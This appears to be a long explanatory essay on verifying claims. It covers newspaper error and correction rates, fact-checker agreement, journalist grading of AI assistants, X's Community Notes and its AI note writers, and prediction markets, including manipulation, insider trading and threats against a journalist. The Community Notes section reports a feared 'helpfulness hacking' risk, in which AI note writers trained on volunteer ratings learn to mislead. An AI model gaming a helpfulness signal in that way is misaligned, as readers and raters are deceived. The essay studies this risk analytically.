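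MediaWell's *Measuring Media Accuracy* describes how researchers can also compare coverage with databases of established events or use evidence that fact-checking sites have already evaluated. These methods don't require asking the source, but they work only where someone else has already recorded the facts. The best-known figures still come from surveys of sources, although those surveys are more than a decade old and cover regional daily newspapers.

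They also count only the errors that got past the newsroom. Nobody knows how many mistakes editors, lawyers and checkers remove before publication, so the detection rate of those steps is unknown.

### Why newspapers correct so few errors

A correction normally begins with a complaint. An editor asks the reporter for notes or recordings, decides whether the complaint is right, and changes the online text, publishes a correction or does nothing. In some countries, people who are dissatisfied with that decision can go to a press regulator or use a legal right of reply.

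In 2007 Maier measured how often newspapers corrected their errors. He counted only objective errors and took the sources' word for them. The sources had identified errors in 1,220 stories, 2,615 in all, and the newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or 1.9%, according to Slate. No newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. The absence of a correction is therefore almost no evidence that a story is accurate. If 48% of all stories contain an error and newspapers correct 1.9% of those, about 47.5% of the uncorrected stories also contain one.

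The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* reports that only 130 of the sources asked for a correction and four got one. That is roughly one request for every nine flawed stories, so granting every request would still have left most of the errors uncorrected. Some errors were as minor as a wrong age or job title, which may be why so few sources asked.

According to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007), Maier suggested that sources may not know whom to contact about mistakes and that editors are reluctant to admit them in public. The journalist and the source may also disagree about whether there was a mistake. Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* adds that newspapers are unwilling to recognise how many errors they make. A newsroom has to conclude that it was wrong before it issues a correction, so it has little independence at this stage.

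### When fact-checkers judge the same claim

Fact-checking organisations, such as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, examine other people's public statements. If a senator says in a speech that crime has doubled, a reporter covering the speech checks that the quote is accurate, while a fact-checker checks whether crime did double. The fact-checker chooses a statement, asks the speaker for evidence, looks for original data, consults experts and publishes a conclusion with its sources. PolitiFact also rates statements on a scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", but FactCheck.org gives no rating.

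Studies of agreement between fact-checkers have reached very different results. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. The two rarely examined the same statement, and when they did, they agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less on statements in between. In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues compared PolitiFact with Snopes, a site that began by investigating rumours, and found 749 claims that both had checked. After allowing for minor differences between the rating scales, they found only one pair of conflicting verdicts.

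These results are compatible. A rumour that a celebrity has died is usually true or false, while a politician's claim about the effect of a tax cut can be partly right. Merging neighbouring ratings also removes the kind of disagreement that Lim found. Fact-checkers therefore seem reliable at identifying plain falsehoods but less reliable at judging how misleading a half-truth is. Agreement between two fact-checkers is also weaker evidence than it looks if both relied on the same experts or data.

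In 2013 Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers have no systematic way to choose which statements to check, that they sometimes combine several claims under one rating, and that they treat predictions and disputed theories of cause and effect as plain facts. Michelle Amazeen replied in 2015 that different fact-checkers usually reach the same verdict on the same statement, which would be surprising if their judgments were arbitrary.

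That reply answers the complaint about ratings better than the complaint about selection. Suppose a fact-checker picks the 20 most doubtful of a politician's 1,000 statements and finds 15 of them false. All 15 verdicts may be right, but they don't imply that the politician is wrong 75% of the time. Using fact-checkers' verdicts to compare AI systems would have the same problem unless the statements were chosen at random.

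### Journalists grade AI assistants

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a test in which journalists graded AI assistants' answers about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes how 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organisers based the questions on what audiences had searched for and did not try to trick the assistants. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

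The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure covers sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising, as well as factual accuracy. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers; one example is a link to an article that did not support the claim. The published counts show significant factual inaccuracies, which could materially mislead a reader, in about 17% of answers.

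Gemini's rank also depends on the measure. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the share of any other assistant, but most of these problems were with sourcing. It had significant factual inaccuracies in 14%, the lowest share of the four, while ChatGPT had the highest at 20%. Bad sourcing is still a serious fault when readers can't judge an answer directly, because they need the source to check it.

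The assistants did worst on fast-moving or disputed subjects. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The test didn't compare the assistants with humans, so it can't show whether they were less reliable than a newspaper. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they have an interest in the result, though hiding the assistants' names prevented the graders from favouring one company. Project teams re-examined every significant problem the journalists had reported, which would have corrected more false alarms than missed errors.

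The figures are also out of date. ChatGPT's default model was then GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a report on an EBU event in July 2026, still relied on the 2025 results.

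Other tests from 2026 had more favourable results but measured different things. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked these stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

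For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Because Full Fact repeated the questions, it also found answers that changed from day to day, which a single round of grading would have missed.

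Like Anthropic's oversight experiments, all these tests used questions that people could already answer.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people post. Community Notes, which began as a pilot on Twitter (now X) in January 2021, gives the job to volunteers. Any of them can write a short note, with sources, on a post that seems misleading. Other volunteers rate the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems, and Meta has stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States.

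An algorithm decides whether the agreement is broad enough. It counts the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and tries to predict each one. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a baseline for all ratings, and *i*ᵤ is how generous the volunteer tends to be. The volunteer's viewpoint is *f*ᵤ and the note's slant is *f*ₙ, and their product is large when the two match. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal after the model has accounted for everything else. X uses *i*ₙ as the note's helpfulness score and shows the note if the score is high enough. The model learns the viewpoints only from the pattern of past ratings, using a technique known as matrix factorisation.

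Suppose 80 volunteers on the left (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 20 on the right (*f*ᵤ = 1) rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the first note helpful, while 80% of each side finds the second helpful. Both notes have 80% approval, so they would tie in a simple vote. But if *μ* is 0.2 and all the volunteers are equally generous, the model gives the first note a slant of −0.5 and a score of 0.3, and the second no slant and a score of 0.6.

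The model also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs enough ratings to offset this. A good note may therefore never appear publicly if few raters see it.

The system requires agreement across one division, which *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes as closely aligned with political ideology. This protects against a partisan majority, but it helps much less with technical claims. People on the left and right may be equally unable to judge a statement about a protein, and their errors would then be correlated in a way the model can't detect. The rule can also keep a true note hidden because one side dislikes it.

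### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes seem to be accurate, at least on one subject. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, in which 97% of the notes examined were entirely accurate. This figure can help a reader decide whether to trust such a note, but it doesn't measure how often misleading posts are caught, because it leaves out those that never received a note.

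Most notes never appear. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) studied about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that 87.9% never received enough votes for a verdict. The share of notes that volunteers rate helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Many of the hidden notes have gone unexamined. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, and a note in effect needs at least ten to appear.

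Notes that were rated helpful got that rating a median of 6.2 hours after they were written, and a mean of 21.7 hours, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025). On health posts, it took a median of 10.4 hours for someone to write a note and another 7.2 for the note to get a verdict. This is faster than journals, which take months to correct an article, but a post can reach most of its audience in a day. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but that drop doesn't help people who had already seen the post.

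X also keeps recalculating notes' scores as ratings arrive, so a note can lose its helpful status and disappear from the post, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains. Later volunteers can therefore correct earlier ones, but some readers will have seen a note that X later withdrew.

### Notes written by AI and rated by people

In June 2025 Li and colleagues, some of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed letting language models write notes while only people rated them. AI could cover more posts and respond sooner, and volunteers would still decide which notes the public saw. They also suggested training the models on the ratings. A reward model would predict how volunteers with different viewpoints would rate a draft, and the note-writing model would learn to produce notes with a high predicted helpfulness score.

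X admitted the first AI writer that September. Anyone can build one, but it has to earn the right to publish. Automated checks examine its 50 latest test notes for working links, abusive language and signs that the note gives an opinion or ignores the post's claim. After that, the number of notes it may publish depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes counted

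The count leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500. On a similar count, human writers average 10.4% helpful notes and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of about 1.4%. X therefore holds large AI writers to a much higher standard than people.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. They used more than 108,000 ratings to compare the 1,614 notes it published with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

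To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, although the difference in the share of notes that would have appeared was not statistically significant. They also modelled individual ratings and concluded that AI notes did better across the political spectrum, but the advantage on the scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning volunteers and only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones.

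AI soon wrote a large share of the notes. A Tow Center analysis in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. By June 2026, one AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues, who built it, work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models it runs on.

The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok research those posts and draft notes, or decline if they find none is needed. Other models then reject drafts that volunteers would probably dislike or whose sources don't match the images in the post. Once volunteers can see a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and may delete it after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers time, and the Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings.

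The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. Equally, volunteers might never have written about some of those posts, which would make the AI's contribution larger. Either way, AI has clearly increased the number of corrections readers see.

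It is much less certain that those corrections are as accurate as the older ones. Miller and colleagues measured helpfulness, speed, views and ratings, but did not have specialists check whether the AI notes were true. The 97% figure comes from a study published before X admitted AI writers. One of the two Grok versions learned from what volunteers had previously found helpful, and the system also filters its drafts for helpfulness. This creates the same incentive to mislead as RLHF, a danger Li and colleagues called "helpfulness hacking" in their proposal. Having specialists grade a random sample of displayed notes for accuracy, half from people and half from AI, would show whether this has happened.

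Li and colleagues also feared that AI would produce more notes than volunteers could rate, and that people would lose interest in writing them. The quota and the deletions seem to have eased the pressure on raters so far. AI's effect on human participation is harder to assess, because participation was already falling. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk* reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024 and that the number mostly declined in 2025. In 2024, before AI took over much of the work, the top 1% of authors already wrote almost a third of the helpful notes.

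AI has concentrated note-writing further. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 27 enrolled AI accounts in its study of the seven months to March 2026. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* objects that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now holds power meant for the community, and that the choice of topics and languages reflects how they set up their bots. By June the largest share belonged to the platform's own company, whose Community Writer uses the same public interface as its rivals and has open code, which makes favouritism easier to detect. But one company now runs the platform, maintains the scoring algorithm and writes most of the successful notes, so the check's independence depends almost entirely on the volunteers who rate them.

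### Betting on errors in the news

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed paying people to find errors. In *News Error Markets*, he observes that publishers could long ago have offered money to anyone who proved a story false, but few did. He complains that nobody has studied whether news sources that employ fact-checkers make fewer errors. He concludes that customers don't care much about accuracy, though they may pay for the prestige of appearing to care.

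Under his scheme, anyone could pay to open a market on a claim in a news story. Traders would bet on whether a named type of judge would find the claim wrong, and readers would see the price as a colour. A claim might turn pink when its chance of error passed 5%, red when it passed 25%, and green when it was very low. A publisher could show confidence in a story by offering to bet against anyone who thought it was wrong.

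Hanson puts the average error rate of claims in news text at about 1% to 2%. This is consistent with Maier's much higher figure for whole stories. If a story makes 40 claims and each has an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 45%.

Judging every claim would cost too much, so the scheme uses a lottery. A small tax on the bets helps pay the judge's fee. Suppose the tax raises $200 and the fee is $1,000. A random draw gives the market a one in five chance of a judgment. If the draw succeeds, every stake grows fivefold and the judge is paid. If it fails, the traders lose their stakes and the market starts again at the last price. The lottery leaves the average value of a bet unchanged, so traders still have a reason to bet on what they believe. Judges examine only about a fifth of such claims.

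This is an ingenious response to limited throughput, and it would suit AI-generated text as well as news. But it requires enough traders to care about an obscure sentence, and Hanson reports no trial of it. A reader of the proposal also objected that most news is storytelling, and that a narrative can mislead even when the names, dates and places are all correct. Traders would have no error to bet on in such a story.

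The market also depends on the judge. Many existing prediction markets settle their bets on news reports, whereas Hanson's would need someone to check the reports. He lets the judge declare that a claim can't be judged, and traders can bet on that outcome too. But if the judge would wrongly approve a false claim, a trader who knows the truth will lose money by betting against the claim, which may then stay green.

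## Prediction markets

Hanson's error markets are only a proposal, but people already bet billions of dollars a month in prediction markets, mostly on sport. Others bet on elections, wars and economic figures, and researchers have run small markets on whether published findings would replicate. The replication markets come closest to checking factual claims. They produce a price, which can change within minutes when new evidence appears.

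### How a price becomes a probability

The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract that pays if a study replicates costs 60 cents. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 15 cents by buying it, and one who puts it at 40% expects to gain 20 cents by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. If well-informed traders keep trading until they see no more profit, the price should end up close to the true probability.

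In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that the market price can differ from traders' average belief. Suppose all traders have the same amount of money and stake all of it. Six in ten think an event has a 65% chance of happening, and the other four think it has a 10% chance. Their bets balance at a price of 60 cents, although the average belief is 43%. Prices can also be wrong because some people bet for fun, or because a contract that pays in five years ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere.

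In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) tested whether prices can be read as probabilities, using 353 million trades at two major exchanges: Kalshi, which US regulators supervise, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. If prices are well calibrated, contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out 70% of the time. On Kalshi, a political contract trading at 70 cents a week before the outcome had about an 83% chance of paying out. Political prices were also too close to 50% on Polymarket. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before the outcome. In most fields, prices more than a month ahead were too close to 50%.

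A reader can correct for such a bias if enough similar contracts have already paid out. That record doesn't exist for new kinds of claims, such as the first forecasts about an unfamiliar technology.

### A market maker that always trades

On an ordinary exchange, every buyer needs a seller, and an obscure claim may attract neither. Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker for this situation, the logarithmic market scoring rule, which will always buy or sell. Let *y* be the number of shares sold that pay $1 if the claim is true, and *n* the number sold that pay $1 if it is false. The rule uses a cost function:

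*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

A trader pays the difference between *C* after the trade and *C* before it. The price of the next small fraction of a "true" share is:

price = e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*))

The market's sponsor chooses *b*, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. With *b* = 100 and no shares sold, the price is 0.50. To raise it to 0.80, a trader has to buy 100 × ln 4, or about 139, "true" shares. These cost 100 × ln 5 − 100 × ln 2, or about $92. The trader gains about $47 if the claim is true and loses the $92 if it is false.

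A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects to make about $19 from this purchase. Stopping at 0.70 would reduce the expected profit to about $17, and going on to 0.90 would reduce it to about $15. The trader therefore does best by moving the price to exactly 0.80. A rule that rewards people for reporting their true probability in this way is called a proper scoring rule. The sponsor pays for these rewards but can never lose more than *b* × ln 2, about $69 here.

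The same arithmetic gives the cost of creating a misleading price. Someone who knows the chance is 50% but pushes the price to 0.80 loses about $22 on average. Another informed trader could earn that $22 by pushing the price back. If no such trader is watching, the false price stays, and $22 is very little for a company that would benefit from the false price. A larger *b* makes manipulation more expensive but also raises the sponsor's possible loss.

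### Betting on replications

In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues ran markets alongside a project repeating psychology studies. The market prices correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes, compared with 58% for a survey of the same participants, according to I2SC's *Prediction Markets for Science*.

The SCORE programme, whose replications succeeded about half the time, collected forecasts on a much larger scale. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two forecasting methods on 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, people answered paid surveys and traded contracts on the outcomes. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each paper in a structured way, and the organisers combined the members' estimates mathematically. Only 37 of the replications were available to test the forecasts.

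The markets and the groups both had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If 19 of the 37 claims replicated and 18 failed, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.76 is roughly 0.60 to 0.92 by a standard formula. The forecasts were almost certainly better than guessing, but 37 claims are too few to tell whether they were mediocre or excellent. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%, a difference of about two claims.

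The forecasters covered about eighteen times as many papers as the replication teams finished. Even mediocre forecasts could help a funder choose which studies to repeat.

*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test on well-known findings in social psychology and decision-making. Participants read the original articles and the replication plans, and each received $50 to trade with for two weeks. Between 37 and 56 people traded on each study. The final prices implied that 70% of the findings would replicate, but only 57% did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.43, with a wide confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.69.

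If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 18 of the 28 studies. Predicting success every time would have been right for 16. The markets ranked the studies better than that comparison suggests, since prices contain more information than a yes or no, but the prices were far too high for the markets to work as a filter.

A much simpler method predicts replication almost as well as prediction markets. Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier markets, in which prices correlated with replication outcomes at 0.58. Sorting the same studies only by whether the original p-value was below 0.005 gave a correlation of 0.46. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Of the findings with p-values below 0.005, 74% replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Traders could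 see the p-values, so the market prices probably partly reflected them. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that markets can complement replications but not replace them.

### Machines that forecast replications

SCORE also paid for automated forecasts, which would be cheaper than recruiting traders. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* describes three AI systems, one of which used simulated markets. The three systems modestly matched the general spread of human judgments but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not.

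Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, put people and algorithms in the same market. They trained simple trading agents on 402 earlier replications. In April 2023 these agents traded for twelve hours on 30 new claims, alone and alongside researchers, under the logarithmic rule. Half of the claims also had a market with only people. The researchers could read the papers, while the agents used 41 measured features of each paper, such as its statistics and journal. The mixed markets had a lower average error than the algorithms alone in four of six fields, and Chakravorti and colleagues present this combination as promising.

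Their published prices support a less favorable conclusion. Thirteen of the 30 claims failed to replicate, and the mixed markets priced only two of these below 50 cents, a detection rate of 15%. They also priced three of the 17 successful claims below 50 cents, a false-alarm rate of 18%. The claims priced at 50 cents or more were therefore slightly less reliable than the full set. On the 15 claims that also had a people-only market, people caught four of the seven failures, and the mixed markets caught none. People wrongly rejected two or three of the other eight claims, depending on which of two conflicting entries is correct.

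These numbers are too small to show that algorithms make such markets worse. But each agent had $500 to trade and each person had $25 per market, so the agents' trades may have kept prices from reflecting what the people knew. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, who wrote their review with help from AI models, point out that the algorithms alone predicted success for all 30 claims. Beating them is therefore weak evidence of skill. The reviewers also object that there were only five claims per field and no margins of error.

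More recent systems do better, though not consistently. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public contest, the Predicting Replicability Challenge. It scored forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Round | Claims tested | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
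|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points higher than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

After the first round, the organisers gave the teams the results to learn from. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, while those in the third came from a project on health behaviour and replicated less often. Some of the teams' skill in the second round may therefore have come from familiarity with one set of studies. Judging an AI system's claims in a new field would be harder still. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it treats automated forecasts as a viable answer to the shortage of reviewers.

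### How accurate the large exchanges are

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market it examined forecast the national race in the 2024 US presidential election more accurately than every model based on polls. Kalshi also beat the poll-based models in the state and Senate races. But the states are not independent tests, because if the polls underestimated one candidate everywhere, a market that allowed for that single error would beat the models in nearly every state.

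Markets on individual House districts did worse. On Kalshi they ran for only six days and attracted little money, so traders had less reason to research them. Markets on most factual claims would have the same problem. According to Le, half of all Kalshi markets had 47 trades or fewer over the life of the contract.

The head of FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts and so competes with the exchanges, analyzed them in Asterisk (2026). Of about 194,000 markets since January 2024, the analysis found 6,797 that might be useful to anyone besides the bettors. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. The useful markets had not become more accurate since early 2025, even though the exchanges had grown enormously.

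The same analysis describes Kalshi's early markets on Covid-19, which drew only about $8,000 each. One asked whether Germany would record more than 35,000 cases in the last week of December 2021. It traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and the answer was yes. There were several large misses. One alone would prove little, since an event priced at 3% should happen occasionally.

### Errors that nobody corrects

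A prediction market can be accurate even when some traders are not sensible, because a few informed traders can profit from the others' mistakes. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites evidence that attempts to push a price away from the truth can even improve accuracy by attracting informed traders. The paper itself studies a failure of this correction on Manifold, a play-money site where traders overestimated how often people would achieve their own goals. The bias persisted because few traders were both well informed and willing to bet against someone's goal.

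Field evidence also suggests that markets correct errors less reliably than the theory implies. In 2025 Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi reported an experiment that randomly disturbed prices in 817 markets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the effect was still detectable 60 days later. A persuasive but false AI claim could produce a similarly lasting error if the only people able to refute it had no interest in trading.

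High trading volume doesn't necessarily mean that many people agree. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) argues that a few rich and experienced traders can dominate a price on Polymarket, and that readers then mistake this price for the view of a crowd. If those traders are the best informed, the price may be more accurate than the average opinion, but the price alone doesn't show whether they are.

### Insiders

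Some traders are well informed because they know secrets. An analytics firm identified suspected insider accounts that made $2.4 million on Polymarket bets about the Iran war and won 98% of the time, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). Orato's *Prediction markets pay dividends on war & people's misery* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a special forces soldier with using classified information to win more than $400,000 betting on the operation that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

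Insiders can make a prediction market's prices more accurate. An employee who knows that a company's drug trial has failed can move the price before the company announces it. Markets could similarly help expose false claims by an AI developer, whose staff often know about failed tests that outsiders never see. But OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, and other developers have the same reasons to forbid it. Outsiders may also stop trading if they expect to lose to insiders, which would leave the market with less money and fewer sources of information.

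### Who decides what happened

When the event is over, someone has to decide which side won. Polymarket uses a system called UMA for this. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a deposit, and anyone can dispute it by posting another. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the outcome, with each vote weighted by the number of tokens behind it.

The procedure is quick and cheap when the outcome is obvious. It works badly when the wording is vague, as with the formal statements of Erdős's problems. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, explains that a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran got stuck in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. An earlier dispute, in a market with $240 million of trading, was over whether clothes worn by Ukraine's president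 counted as a suit.

Voters can also have money on the outcome. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* summarizes a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that nine accounts held nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes. According to the report, in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter had held a position in the market being judged. Gensyn, which is working on a rival system, also describes a $7 million market on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States in which, by its account, one person with more than a quarter of the tokens forced a "yes" without any evidence that the deal existed. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

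Gensyn would let a language model give the first answer, with its weights and instructions fixed before trading starts so that nobody's bets could influence it. Token holders could overturn the answer only with a large majority. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, Gensyn calculates that the best threshold is 95% of the vote. An attacker would then need 95% to overturn a correct answer, but anyone with a little over 5% could block the correction of a wrong one. The design therefore suits questions that the model almost always gets right, such as yesterday's temperature. It would be a poor way to judge a difficult claim by another AI system, because the two models could make the same mistake and a small group of voters could then prevent its correction.

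### Pressure on the sources

Most contracts name a source that settles the bet, so a bettor who can change the source does not need to influence the vote. In November 2025, Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Polymarket relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research group in Washington. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that, just before the market closed, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance. The advance disappeared from the map after the bet paid out.

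Some bettors stood to earn as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. ISW called the edit to its map unauthorised and apologised in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which did not mention betting. ISW soon removed a researcher's name from its website, but nobody has shown publicly that this person placed a bet or took a payment. ISW told reporters that it had never agreed to let its maps settle bets. It corrected the map within a day, which is fast for a publisher but was too late for the traders on the losing side.

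Bettors have also threatened a journalist, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*. On 10 March 2026 he reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules did not count missiles that Israel had intercepted. Those who had bet on "no" needed the report to say that fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen there instead.

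*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers first asked politely for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged email in which Fabian appeared to agree to one, and a colleague at another outlet was offered a share of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man sent death threats, mentioned Fabian's parents and siblings, and wrote that the report would cost him and others $900,000. Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

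Fabian resisted, but worried that another journalist might accept the money. Journalism had worked as an independent check on this event partly because nobody cared whether one missile had hit a forest or broken up above it, until the market gave thousands of people a financial stake in the answer. Bettors in a large market on whether an AI-designed drug works could put the same pressure on the statistician who analyses the trial.

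### When the traders are AI systems

AI systems now trade in these markets. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the founder of a company called Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. In a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. The blog concludes that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters had become too close in skill to rank, but the AI systems are much faster and cheaper. One worked for five minutes, at a cost of $8, on a question about halving the rate of colds, and cited 212 sources.

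A language model without such tools does much worse. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 past Polymarket questions without web access. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. A forecaster who knew only how often the answer was yes would have scored about 0.216. Newer models have replaced these, and the tournament results suggest that searching for current evidence makes a large difference.

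Cheap AI traders could solve the problem of thin markets because they can research claims that no person would take the time to investigate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found in a simulation that prices followed an asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. The models in that simulation all had the same accurate information. When *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* gave agents different pieces of information, the agents struggled to combine the pieces as the puzzle became more complex.

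AI traders are also likely to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) ran markets with ten agents based on one small model, and the agents were often all right or all wrong together. It measures the loss by estimating how many independent forecasters *N* traders are worth when their errors have an average correlation of *ρ*:

effective forecasters = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

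In the test on Polymarket questions, the six models' errors had a correlation of 0.62 on events that happened after their training. At that correlation, ten traders would be worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a million only 1.6.

As successful AI traders accumulate money, prices will increasingly reflect their judgment. This need not make prices less accurate, and if the AI systems have a long record of good forecasts on similar questions, a reader should prefer their judgment to that of less accurate humans. But if the claim also came from an AI system, the traders setting the price may be very similar to that system, so the market may not provide an independent check. Human traders who disagree can still bet against the price, but after losing to better forecasters on many other questions, few may have the money or confidence to do so.

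### Prices forecast verdicts

A trader earns money by predicting how a contract will settle, which may not match the truth. Suppose a contract pays $1 if referees accept a paper, and a trader knows that the paper contains a fatal error. If referees miss such errors 70% of the time, the trader should still pay up to 70 cents. The price in a perfectly efficient market would therefore reflect how often referees miss such errors. Similarly, in the replication markets, a contract on a true finding with a small effect should trade well below $1, because a new study could easily miss the effect.

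A market can therefore estimate a verdict before it arrives and use a few expensive verdicts to help assess many claims. SCORE's forecasters could take 3,000 papers seriously because other researchers might replicate any of them. Without the replications, there would have been no results to check the forecasts against, and nobody could have calculated an AUC. Researchers have proposed ways to reward forecasts that no outcome ever settles, but these have to use other people's or models' opinions instead of an outcome.

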